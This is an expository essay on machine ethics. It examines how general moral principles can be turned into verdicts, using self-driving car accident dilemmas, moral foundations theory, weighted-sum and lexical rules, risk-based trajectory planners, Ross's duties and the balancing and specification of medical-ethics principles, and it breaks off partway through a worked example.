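# From general moral principles to verdicts on particular dilemmas: weighting, consistency and culture in machine ethics

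## From moral foundations to a verdict on a case

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should act when their actions can help or harm people. One of its central problems, which predates machines, is that people who accept the same moral principles still disagree about particular cases. A principle is a general statement of what counts for or against an act, and most people accept some, such as doing no harm, treating people fairly and leaving others free to live as they choose. In a hard case, these principles favour different options, and their wording does not settle which should take priority. Such a case calls for a verdict, the judgement that one option is right, or at least less wrong.

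Self-driving cars have made the problem concrete. In an accident dilemma, a vehicle cannot avoid harm, and its path determines who suffers it. A human driver mostly reacts within a fraction of a second, whereas programmers have months to work on a car's response, and what they write or neglect to write determines in advance how it will behave.

There are three broad views of how to get from principles to verdicts. The first is that people can rank or weight the principles in advance and then calculate the verdict. The second is that no formula can replace judgement about the particular case. The third is that one should collect people's verdicts on many cases and infer the weights from them. All three need an account of the conflicting concerns, and psychologists have supplied a well-known one.

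### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory began with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Craig Joseph. Their paper *Intuitive ethics* (2004) argued that people are born prepared for certain moral intuitions, from which cultures build their different virtues. The dominant tradition in moral psychology, which went back to Lawrence Kohlberg, had traced all of morality to justice. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), a restatement of the theory, compares moral intuition with taste. The world's cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please a tongue with the same five kinds of receptor. Moral foundations, the broad concerns that underlie people's moral judgements, correspond to these receptors.

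They list five foundations and tie each to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Care is tied to protecting children, fairness to getting the benefits of two-way partnerships, loyalty to holding a coalition together, authority to getting on within a hierarchy, and sanctity to avoiding disease. A foundation's current triggers can differ greatly from its original ones. The distress of one's own child originally triggered care, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Current triggers for fairness include broken vending machines.

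The list of foundations has kept changing. In *Intuitive ethics*, a talk given a few months after the founding paper, Haidt (2005) counted four mental modules: harm, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity. Loyalty later became a separate foundation. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reports that the team wrote eleven new questions about liberty because libertarians had objected that the theory's questionnaire missed the value they cared about most. Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation the same year, and a member of the team wrote in a Scientific American guest post, *Morality and Political Psychology*, that it was certain to enter the next version.

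*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality in the next version of the questionnaire, the MFQ-2. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that psychologists have mostly studied.) Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality covers intuitions about people getting rewards that match their merit or contribution. The two are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can want merit to count and also want less inequality. Care, loyalty, authority and purity (their name for sanctity) bring the total back to six, without liberty. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* still mentions liberty as a potential addition, alongside honor and ownership. For accident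 dilemmas, liberty is worth keeping even if it is not an official foundation, because it is natural to ask who freely took on the risk.

Moral foundations theory describes how people judge. Graham and colleagues call their project "descriptive, not normative" and disclaim any attempt to say what is morally right. This matters because their table of current triggers lists immigration and "deviant sexuality" under sanctity. This may well describe what some people find disgusting, but an engineer who took it as an instruction would badly misread it.

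Other lists of moral principles are meant to guide action. The British philosopher W. D. Ross drew up a set of duties, including keeping promises and not injuring others, and medical ethicists work with four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. People test such lists by argument, whereas Graham and colleagues select moral foundations by evidence, including whether a concern is common in people's judgements of others, triggers quick feelings, and appears across many cultures. Anyone who uses the foundations to decide how a machine should act must therefore also defend the premise that a machine should give weight to whatever people in fact care about.

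### What a foundation leaves open

Even if we grant the premise for now, the foundations do not produce a verdict. Atari and colleagues define care as intuitions about avoiding emotional and physical damage to another person. When one path kills three people and the other kills three different people, that definition does not determine which path to choose. Getting from the list to a verdict also requires an interpretation of each principle, a measure of how far each option serves or violates it, a weight for it, and a rule for combining the results.

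A reading of a principle is an account of what it requires in the kind of case at hand. Care might mean saving as many lives as possible, saving as many years of life as possible, or helping the most vulnerable first. Fairness has been split into equal treatment and just deserts, which often support different acts. Liberty is ambiguous too. Iyer and colleagues analysed 3,732 people's answers to eleven questions and found that they fell into two groups, one about liberty from government and in economic life (the successful may enjoy their wealth as they see fit) and the other about liberty of lifestyle. The two correlated at only 0.27. Self-described liberals averaged 3.89 on lifestyle liberty and 2.32 on the economic kind, so a question about how much "liberty" matters to a liberal needs to specify which kind.

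The next step is to measure how badly each option does under a given reading. Psychologists have instruments for measuring how wrong a violation seems when nothing justifies it. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used one of these, a Polish version of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and had people rate 21 short scenes from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). In one, a boy skips a queue because his friend works there; in another, a man forbids his wife to wear clothes that he has not approved. Such ratings were not designed for choices in which every option violates something, and queue-jumping is far less serious than a fatal crash.

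A weight is how much a principle counts against the others when they conflict. In the theory's main questionnaire, people rate how relevant each kind of concern is to their thinking, and how far they agree with statements about it, on scales from 0 to 5. These ratings show how strongly a person holds each concern, but they are not weights, because people rate the concerns one at a time and can give everything a 5. A weight has to show how much of one concern a person would give up for the sake of another.

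A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale used for scoring. Doubling every score for liberty and halving its weight leaves every total unchanged. So two people who give liberty a weight of 0.3 haven't agreed on how much it should count unless they also agree on what a full point of liberty looks like.

The last addition is a rule for combining the scores into a verdict. The obvious candidate is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results, which allows a large gain on one principle to make up for a loss on another. Allowing this is a substantive moral claim, and someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever the benefit will reject it and want a ranking of principles or a veto instead.

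Assuming a single moral foundation does not avoid these problems either. Graham and colleagues use the term "monists" for people who trace morality to one value, commonly justice or sensitivity to harm. A monist about harm needs no weights between principles and no rule for combining them, but must still decide what counts as harm and how to measure it. In the scene that follows, the interpretation of harm is enough to change the outcome.

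### The car with failed brakes

In one dilemma from the Moral Machine website, a car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used the website to collect millions of people's choices in such dilemmas for *The Moral Machine experiment*.

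We can score each foundation's support for swerving from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly in favour). Four foundations are enough for this example, and all the numbers are illustrative rather than taken from an experiment.

- **Care** scores 0. Three people die either way, and this reading counts every life equally.
- **Fairness** scores 0, read as equal treatment, because neither group has a claim to better treatment than the other.
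- **Liberty** scores +0.5. The passengers chose to ride in the car and so accepted its risks; the pedestrians did not.
- **Authority** scores −0.5. The pedestrians ignored the signal, which counts against killing others to save them.

With a weight for each foundation, the sum runs as follows.

| Foundation | Weight | Score for swerving | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
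| Fairness | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Liberty | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Authority | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +0.10 |

The total is above zero, so the car swerves and the passengers die.

If care is instead read as saving years of life, and nothing else changes, it counts against swerving, because the passengers, a child among them, have many more years ahead than three elderly pedestrians. With an assumed score of −0.6, care contributes 0.4 × −0.6 = −0.24, the total falls to −0.14, and the car stays on course, killing the pedestrians. Any care score below −0.25 would have reversed the verdict.

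Swapping the weights of liberty and authority in the first reading, where lives count equally, gives authority 0.3 and liberty 0.1. Liberty then contributes +0.05 and authority −0.15, so the total is −0.10 and the car again stays. Care and fairness hold 0.6 of the weight between them, but both score zero, so the decision depends entirely on whether liberty outweighs authority. Even for someone who sincerely says that care matters most to them, the ranking of these two lesser concerns would decide who dies.

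Smaller choices also affect the total. If fairness means proportionality instead of equality, the pedestrians' part in creating the danger starts to count against them. A fairness score of −0.5 brings the original total to exactly zero, and a score of −0.6 brings it to −0.02, so the car does not swerve. The signal then enters the sum twice, once as disobedience and once as desert. The arithmetic can't settle whether this is double counting or two separate objections to the same act. The liberty score is also open to challenge, since the boy did not consent to anything; an adult put him in the car. If only the two adults' consent counts and liberty drops to about +0.33, the total falls to +0.05, which is still enough for the car to swerve.

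The table also leaves out loyalty and sanctity, which in effect gives them a weight of zero. Loyalty, at least, clearly bears on the case, because a passenger might well think that a car owes something to the people inside it. If we give loyalty a weight of 0.1 and a score of −1, and reduce each of the other weights by a tenth to make room, the total comes to −0.01.

With the original scores, a rule that only counts foundations for and against gives no verdict, because one favours swerving, one opposes it and two are neutral. Another rule lets any foundation veto an option that violates it by half a point or more. This leaves the car with no permitted option while it is still moving at speed, because authority rules out swerving and liberty rules out staying (liberty's score for staying is −0.5, the reverse of its score for swerving).

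Invented weights prove little, because one can always pick numbers close to a tipping point, but weights based on survey data are not much steadier. Iyer and colleagues sorted 3,094 people into three clusters by their answers on the five foundations and liberty. One cluster was mostly liberal, one was mostly libertarian, and the third had conservatives as its largest group. Suppose we ignore the warning about endorsements and use each cluster's average scores for care, fairness, lifestyle liberty and authority as weights, scaled to add up to 1. If lives count equally, the car swerves under all three sets of weights, with totals of +0.07 for the mostly liberal cluster, +0.14 for the mostly libertarian one and just above zero for the one with the most conservatives. If care is read as years of life, the totals become −0.09, +0.02 and −0.15 respectively, so the car stays under two of the three.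 These totals don't predict how the people in each cluster would judge the scene. But on these figures, the verdict depends more on which of the two readings of "care" is chosen than on the political differences between the clusters.

This freedom is also worrying because people can use it to defend verdicts they have already reached. Haidt's view, which Graham and colleagues build into the theory, is that moral judgements mostly arrive as quick intuitions and that reasoning follows, chiefly to defend them to other people. They liken people to intuitive lawyers rather than intuitive scientists. A weighted sum suits this kind of defence because it can be adjusted to fit the intuition. Someone who feels at once that the boy must live can decide that care is about years of life, and someone who recoils from a car that runs down pedestrians can decide that the passengers accepted the risk. Each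 can then produce a total that supports their first reaction. A sum can justify a verdict only if whoever relies on it fixed the reading, the measure, the weights and the rule before looking at the answer.

Official bodies have begun to supply the readings. Awad and colleagues describe the rules that a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017, one of which prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. A car that followed it could not count years of life, so care would stay at 0. The same rule also bars those who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who do not. This would settle the case for the pedestrians only if walking out against a signal does not count as taking part in creating the risk, so the rule itself needs a reading.

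The weights are harder to settle, because a commission, a manufacturer, the car's owner and the public all have some claim to set them, and there is no reason to expect these parties to agree. Weights that look sensible for one crash must also be used for the next. A person who counts lives equally when all the victims are old, but counts remaining years of life once there is a boy in the car, has changed the weighting between cases. This leaves open who should settle the interpretation, who should set the weights, and whether anyone can keep both consistent from case to case.

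## The view that principles can be ranked or weighted in advance

The simplest way to stop weights from shifting between cases is to fix them in advance. People who hold this view want a stated rule that takes the facts of a case and returns a verdict. Anyone who applies the rule to two crashes with the same features gets the same answer, even if one of the victims is a friend. Critics can also test the rule on thousands of imagined crashes and object to the results before anyone is hurt, whereas they can examine a decision made in the moment only afterwards.

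An explicitly programmed machine also has weights, whether or not anyone states them. A car that drives faster arrives sooner but is more likely to crash, so any rule for choosing its speed trades safety against time. *Ethics2vec* (2025) derives the relative weights of accident risk and lateness from such rules. The most careful rules in its example allow a small rise in accident risk only in return for a very large cut in the risk of being late. Engineers who decline to choose weights therefore still build them in, and outsiders find them hard to dispute because they are unstated.

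The political philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for priority rules in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the question of how to rank or weigh several basic principles the priority problem, and he objected to theories that list principles and leave the weighing to intuition. If two people accept the same list but weigh it differently, and neither can give reasons for their weights, he argued, rational discussion between them ends. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* quotes Henry Richardson's related complaint that when people balance principles by intuition, the results are arbitrary and lack rational grounding.

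A rule for ranking or weighting principles meets Rawls's standard only if its author can defend its order or weights. Assigning liberty a weight of 0.3 makes a disagreement precise, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2.

### Lexical ordering

Rawls's own solution did without numbers. A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. A lexical ordering treats principles in the same way:

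1. Compare all the options on the highest-ranked principle and discard all but the best.
2. If only one option is left, choose it and stop.
3. If several options tie, compare those on the next principle and again keep only the best.
4. Continue until one option is left or the principles run out.

Rawls ranked equal basic liberties above his principle for social and economic inequalities. Furlan lists several others who rank principles in medical ethics. Tristram Engelhardt puts autonomy above beneficence (doing good). Robert Veatch proposes a partial ranking that puts principles that are not about consequences before those that are. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser also propose a partial ranking, with the avoidance of harm above their other principles. Engineers have used rankings too. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a planner from 2020 that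 ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order.

A lexical ranking of principles is attractive because nobody has to say how much of one good is worth how much of another. It works badly when a tiny difference on a high-ranked principle conflicts with a huge difference on a lower one. Suppose a car's software ranks the safety of bystanders above the safety of passengers, and the car has two options. Braking in its lane exposes a bystander to a one-in-a-million chance of death and gives each of four passengers a 90% chance of dying. Steering onto the verge raises the bystander's chance to two in a million and leaves the passengers unhurt. Under the lexical rule, the car brakes because that is slightly safer for the bystander, even though 3.6 passengers would be expected to die. The passengers' safety plays no part in the decision.

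Such cases are common because risks vary continuously. Two paths almost never tie exactly on bystander risk, so passenger safety would almost never affect the choice. Rawls conceded that a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct. He thought that the higher principles must make limited demands that people can meet, so that the lower ones come into play. A society can meet such a demand by giving everyone the same basic liberties, but a moving car cannot reduce the risk to bystanders to zero.

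Defenders can reply by adding a threshold, so that small differences count as ties. If the software ignores differences in bystander risk of less than ten in a million, braking and steering tie, and the passengers' safety decides in favour of the verge. This repairs the example but breaks others. Take three paths:

| Path | Risk to a bystander | Risk to the passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 in a million | 30% |
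| B | 8 in a million | 20% |
| C | 16 in a million | 10% |

B beats A, because the bystander risks count as tied and the passengers are safer. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a difference of 16 in a million in bystander risk is too large to ignore. Each path loses to another, so the car's choice could depend on the order in which its software compares them.

A fixed ceiling avoids the circle. If any bystander risk under ten in a million is acceptable, A and B pass, C fails, and the car takes B. But a path at 9 in a million passes and a path at 11 fails, even if the path at 11 would save everyone in the car. Somebody also has to choose the ceiling. It is hard to see how they could do so without asking how much danger to passengers would justify a little more danger to bystanders, which is the question the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

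### The weighted sum

The weighted sum from the brake-failure scene answers the question openly. With any number of options, the rule selects the option *a* with the largest total of weights *w* times scores *s*:

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

In the choice between braking and steering onto the verge, braking would come out ahead only if a bystander's life counted 3.6 million times as much as a passenger's. Someone can therefore give bystanders extra weight, on the grounds that they never agreed to the ride, and still avoid the absurd conclusion that the car should brake.

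A weighted sum needs a common scale, so that a point on one principle is always worth the same number of points on another. It also needs the principles to contribute independently, so that a given score on one principle adds the same amount to an option's total whatever its scores on the others.

A fixed rate of exchange also rules out some compromises. Suppose that one option scores 1 on care and 0 on fairness, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.45 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 0.45. One of the principles must have a weight of at least 0.5, so the option that scores 1 on that principle always beats the compromise. Many people would pick the compromise because it abandons neither principle, but no set of weights can represent that preference.

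### A planner that weighs risks

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) builds a weighted sum into driving software. The planner runs continuously, not just in accident dilemmas, and it distributes risks instead of choosing victims. At each time step it generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk that each path creates for each road user, turns these risks into a score, and selects the path with the lowest score.

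Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). The team estimated harm from American crash records, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person. They deliberately left out age and gender. The cost of a path's risks is then

J(risk) = w(B)·J(B) + w(E)·J(E) + w(M)·J(M) − w(B)·J(R)

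with these terms:

- **J(B), the Bayes principle**, is the average risk across all road users.
- **J(E), the equality principle**, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **J(M), the maximin principle**, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It draws on Rawls's concern for the worst-off.
- **J(R), the responsibility principle**, deducts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. The deduction is never complete, because the planner would then ignore those people's safety altogether.

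A fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, sets a limit that the planner may exceed only when no path below it exists. In normal driving, the cost function also includes travel time and comfort, but when no valid path is left, it includes only risk. The design therefore combines a weighted sum with elements of a lexical ordering.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms can conflict. A car is driving between a truck and a cyclist and can stay closer to either one. The truck driver is in no danger, and nobody has broken a rule.

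| | Closer to the cyclist | Closer to the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist: probability × harm | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 |
| Passenger: probability × harm | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Bayes (average of these two risks) | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Equality (difference between them) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Maximin (greatest harm, γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Total cost, each weight 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

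The path closer to the cyclist has the lower total cost only because of the maximin term. Without it, the costs would be 0.14 for that path and 0.07 for the one closer to the truck. The maximin term is so large because it ignores probability, and it would dominate even more on the road, where collision risks are far smaller than in this example. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the power γ to offset this. If γ is 10, the maximin costs shrink to about 0.001 and 0.028, the totals become 0.141 and 0.098, and the car moves towards the truck. Equal weights therefore do not give the three principles equal influence, and an exponent that looks technical can determine who bears the risk.

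The team used equal weights as an example and left the real ones to a future social consensus. They tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own vehicle's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to the vehicle itself were about as low with the team's planner as with the selfish one, while the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team could not meaningfully test the responsibility principle.

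Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the equal weights with averages from an online survey. In each of nine questions, 247 people chose between two ways of distributing risk across two strangers. The average weights were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. For 80.6% of the participants, some weighted sum of the three principles matched all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit such a sum about 7% of the time. This is decent evidence that a weighted sum can describe such choices. But the questions mentioned only probabilities and harms, and most participants were men, mainly in their twenties. The participants also disagreed widely, with maximin weights spread over about 85 percentage points.

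With these weights, the simulation produced the following harm. Each figure adds up the severity of all injuries, each rated on the scale from 0 to 1, and the total includes injuries to the car's own passengers.

| Planner | Harm to pedestrians and cyclists | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes only | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 1.50 | 15.21 |
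| Selfish | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The weighted planner cut total harm by only 2% compared with the selfish one, but it more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Bayes alone protected them nearly as well and had the lowest total harm, so the two fairness principles added little. Maximin is meant to protect whoever is worst off, but when each principle was used alone, it protected pedestrians and cyclists the least. There were few accidents, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Even so, the results show that a principle's stated aim does not reliably predict its effect inside a planner.

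Later work by Li and Okhrin kept the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, equally weighted, but used them to train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The training rewarded good driving while trying to keep the ethical cost under a limit. In 75 real-traffic scenarios new to the software, the average risk to others was 0.071 under the strictest limit, compared with 0.099 for a version trained only to protect its own vehicle and 0.398 for one trained without any such cost. The scores varied a lot between scenarios, so the gap between 0.071 and 0.099 is much less certain than the gap between 0.071 and 0.398.

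Training weakens one of the main arguments for a stated formula, because critics can still read the formula's weights but cannot tell from them how a car trained with it will behave. Li and Okhrin also trained versions that lacked one component of their method, and these did not reliably stay under the cost limit, although they used the same ethical formula.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, mention a published criticism that some of the original planner's principles can directly oppose each other. They also object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Its estimate may show that the car can safely cut in ahead of a slower vehicle, while that vehicle's driver, who has barely seen the car, faces much more uncertainty. They built a planner that averages the car's own risk with the risk from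 other road users' perspectives, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, it raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22%. The team had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so these results depend partly on assumptions about what other people can see.

### The additive fallacy

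Better measurement would not help if the contributions of different principles depend on one another. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that they may well. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If the verdicts differ, they conclude that the factor matters in general, and if the verdicts agree, that it never does. Kagan pointed out that this method works only if a factor makes the same difference everywhere, as it would if moral factors simply added up.

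Cases of self-defence suggest that principles don't have fixed weights. Pushing an innocent person into a pit seems much worse than failing to warn them about it, which suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But if the person is trying to kill you and only the fall will stop them, pushing them seems no worse than failing to warn them. A fixed penalty for doing harm would give the wrong verdict in one of these cases. The pattern makes sense if self-defence multiplies the penalty by zero.

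A defender of the sum can redescribe the factor, for example by saying that the penalty applies only to harming someone who is not attacking you, in which case it never applied to harming the aggressor. But each change of this kind adds an item to the list, and we have to know the right verdict before we can make it. With enough factors chosen to fit, a sum can match any set of verdicts, but it then gives no guidance about new cases.

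Another reply is that pushing the aggressor is still slightly worse than keeping quiet, but not by enough to make it wrong, since two acts can have different totals and both be permitted. This is fair, but it does not account for people who compare the two acts directly and find them equally bad.

The best reply is to keep the formula but stop simply adding the factors. Kagan's argument counts against adding, not against rules in general, and a programmer can easily let one factor multiply another. But this makes the rule much harder to set and inspect. A simple sum of six principles needs six weights, but once the principles can interact, each of the 15 pairs may need its own adjustment, and so may larger groups. How much the principle of care counts would also depend on how the case stands on the other five.

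### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Whether people reach moral judgements by adding up separate considerations is partly an empirical question. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, in *Deciphering moral intuition*, tested a model in which a moral judgement combines three quick evaluations: of the agent's character and intentions, of the deed, and of the consequences. These match the concerns of virtue ethics, duty-based ethics and consequentialism respectively. When the evaluations conflict, two positive evaluations can outweigh a negative one. For example, good intentions and a good outcome can excuse a bad deed.

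In their first experiment, 525 people read eight versions of a story about a man whose doctor suspects that he has syphilis. The versions differed in whether he had been faithful to his wife or had cheated on her, whether he told her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lied, and whether he turned out to be healthy or ill. Participants rated how acceptable his conduct was, from 1 to 10. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points, faithfulness by 1.86 and the healthy outcome by 0.55.

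A second experiment gave each of 786 people one version of the syphilis story and one version of a hijacking story. In the hijacking story, a martial arts instructor wants either to protect innocent people or to keep some stolen jewels. He either calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone else on the plane either is saved or dies.

| Effect of the good version on the rating | Syphilis | Hijacking |
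| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | +2.05 | +0.50 |
| Deed | +4.17 | +1.46 |
| Consequence | +1.21 | +2.93 |

Dubljević and colleagues conclude that the strength of the three components depends on the context. This counts against fixed weights but doesn't rule them out, because each effect is a weight multiplied by a difference in scores. Five deaths are a far worse outcome than a curable disease, so consequences could have a larger effect in the hijacking even if their weight stayed the same. The smaller effect of the deed is harder to explain with fixed weights, unless crippling a hijacker is a much milder wrong than lying to one's wife.

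The way the components interact is more direct evidence against addition. In the second experiment, having been faithful raised the husband's rating by only 0.06 points if he lied and turned out to be ill, compared with about 3.4 if he told the truth and was ill. No single weight for character fits both figures. The rating scale may explain some of this, since both liars scored below 2, which left little room for lower ratings. At the top of the scale, the separate effects in the hijacking add up to 11 out of 10 when everything goes well, so the actual rating had to be lower than their sum.

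Counting good and bad evaluations does no better. A faithful husband who lies and turns out to be healthy has two good evaluations out of three, but his average rating was 4.3, below the middle of the scale. A greedy instructor who cripples the hijacker and saves everyone has only one good evaluation, but his average rating was 7.7.

Dubljević proposed the model for self-driving cars in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Software would evaluate agent, deed and consequence separately and then combine the results, so that breaking a law would count for less when the intention and the outcome were both good. This would cover more of what people care about than a planner based mainly on risk, but it would require information that a car rarely has. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road differs morally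 from one fleeing for their life, and that their algorithm has only limited information.

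## The view that no formula can replace judgement

Some philosophers agree that concerns such as care and fairness matter, but believe that no ranking or set of weights can replace a person's judgement of the particular case. For example, a driver who sees an attacker chasing a man into the road does not blame the man for crossing against the signal. Programmers could write an exception for people fleeing for their lives, but they would soon need others, for a father chasing a toddler or for someone who cannot see the signal. These philosophers think nobody could list all the exceptions in advance.

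People who hold this view disagree about how far principles can still guide judgement. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) kept a list of duties and left only the weighing of them to judgement. Medical ethicists have tried to make the weighing more disciplined, or to avoid it by making their principles more precise. Particularists go furthest and hold that sound moral judgement does not depend on having general principles.

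### Ross's duties

Ross drew his theory from ordinary thinking about promises. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. You ought to stop, even though this means breaking the promise. A utilitarian would explain that stopping does more good. Ross tested this explanation on a case in which keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good. He had no doubt that he should then keep the promise, but if only the amount of good mattered, it would make no difference which he did. He concluded that keeping promises and relieving distress are separate duties, and that relieving distress is the weightier one in the accident case.

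His list of duties was:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation: making up for wrongs that one has done
- gratitude: returning the services of others
- justice: preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit
- beneficence: improving other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure
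- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

He did not claim that the list was complete. According to *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, his later discussion shortens it to five, because it treats justice and self-improvement as forms of beneficence. Many everyday rules are compounds of these basic duties. The duty to obey the law, for example, rests on gratitude for what the state provides, on an implicit promise that people make by living there, and on the good that laws do. In the case of the car with failed brakes, a pedestrian who ignored the signal would therefore have done wrong only insofar as this was ungrateful, broke an implicit promise or endangered others, so "authority" could not be scored separately.

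Ross called his duties "prima facie", but he apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may be false. Many philosophers now prefer the term "pro tanto duty", meaning a duty that always counts in favour of an act but that another duty can outweigh. Your promise to your friend still counts when you stop to help at the accident. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person, and neither would make sense if the accident had cancelled the promise. If keeping the promise and helping the victims were absolute duties, by contrast, every available act would be wrong, much as the veto rule left the car with no permitted option.

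Ross offered no method for the weighing itself. We study the situation until we form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing there than the others. He did say that not injuring people is normally more binding than helping them, which is why we don't think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, and that promises normally come before acts of kindness. But a great enough good can justify breaking a minor promise, so the ordering is not lexical. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* describes the lighter duty as starting with a handicap, though it can still outweigh the other.

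Someone who favours weighted sums could accept all of Ross's examples by keeping the weight of fidelity fixed and varying the scores. Breaking a trivial promise might score −0.1 on fidelity, and breaking a solemn one −0.9. But the scores are hard to assign. To decide that breaking a promise to a dying friend scores −0.9, one apparently has to ask what would justify breaking it, which is the judgement the score was meant to replace.

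Critics objected that Ross's theory gives people no principle for deciding what to do when duties conflict. Ross answered that his utilitarian rivals were no better off. Those who recognise several kinds of good, such as knowledge and pleasure, must sometimes choose between them, and they too can only offer an opinion about which is greater. This is a fair reply to those rivals, but it shows only that they share the problem. Rawls's complaint still applies when two people's considered opinions differ.

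### Balancing the four principles of medical ethics

Hospitals cannot always wait for such disagreements to resolve themselves. The most influential attempt to help them is the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which works with the four principles of respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions about their treatment), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly). Like Ross's duties, each of the four always counts but can lose to another. (Whether people who endorse these principles also decide by them is an empirical question, which Katie Page has tested.)

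Furlan objects that Beauchamp never shows why we should accept these four principles in particular. Beauchamp supports them with considered judgements, meaning judgements that a competent person makes impartially and can apply to all relevantly similar cases. But a utilitarian's belief that happiness is what matters could meet the same conditions, and so could Kant's supreme principle of morality.

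In their early editions, Beauchamp and Childress resolved conflicts by balancing, which means deciding in the particular case which of several conflicting principles weighs more. To keep this from becoming a matter of mere preference, they set conditions for overriding a principle:

1. There are good reasons to act on the overriding principle rather than on the one that gives way.
2. The aim that justifies overriding it has a realistic prospect of success.
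3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. Those who act keep its bad effects to a minimum.
6. They treat everyone affected impartially.

Suppose a young child will die without a blood transfusion, and the parents refuse it because they are Jehovah's Witnesses. Doctors who want to override the parents can point out that the child's life is at stake and that transfusions carry little risk. They must also show that the transfusion is likely to work and that no bloodless treatment would do. They should override only the refusal of blood and leave other decisions about the child to the parents. They should also explain what they are doing, let the parents stay with the child, and be prepared to override parents who refuse for non-religious reasons.

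These conditions rule out much careless or high-handed treatment. But only the first directly concerns which principle weighs more, and it requires good reasons without specifying how good they must be. If the transfusion had a 30% chance of saving the child and serious side effects, two conscientious doctors could apply every condition and still disagree.

### Specification

Henry Richardson objected that balancing principles by intuition is arbitrary, hides people's real reasons and gives them "an excuse for laziness". In 1990, he proposed specification instead, which means adding details to a general principle about who, when and how until it determines what to do in a kind of case. As Furlan sets out Richardson's conditions, anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the original norm and have real content rather than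 just create an exception.

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with advanced dementia has pneumonia and will probably die without a ventilator. Years earlier, she signed a statement refusing ventilation if she ever reached this state. Her son wants the doctors to ventilate her. Beneficence seems to favour the ventilator, and respect for autonomy seems to oppose it, but "respect autonomy" does not say how to respect someone who can no longer decide. We can specify it step by step:

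1. Respect people's autonomy.
2. Respect patients' autonomy by following the decisions about treatment that they make while competent.
3. Respect the autonomy of patients who are no longer competent by following the directives that they wrote while they were.
4. Do so when the directive is clear and relevant to the situation.
5. Do so when the directive is clear and relevant and still expressed the patient's wishes when she lost competence.

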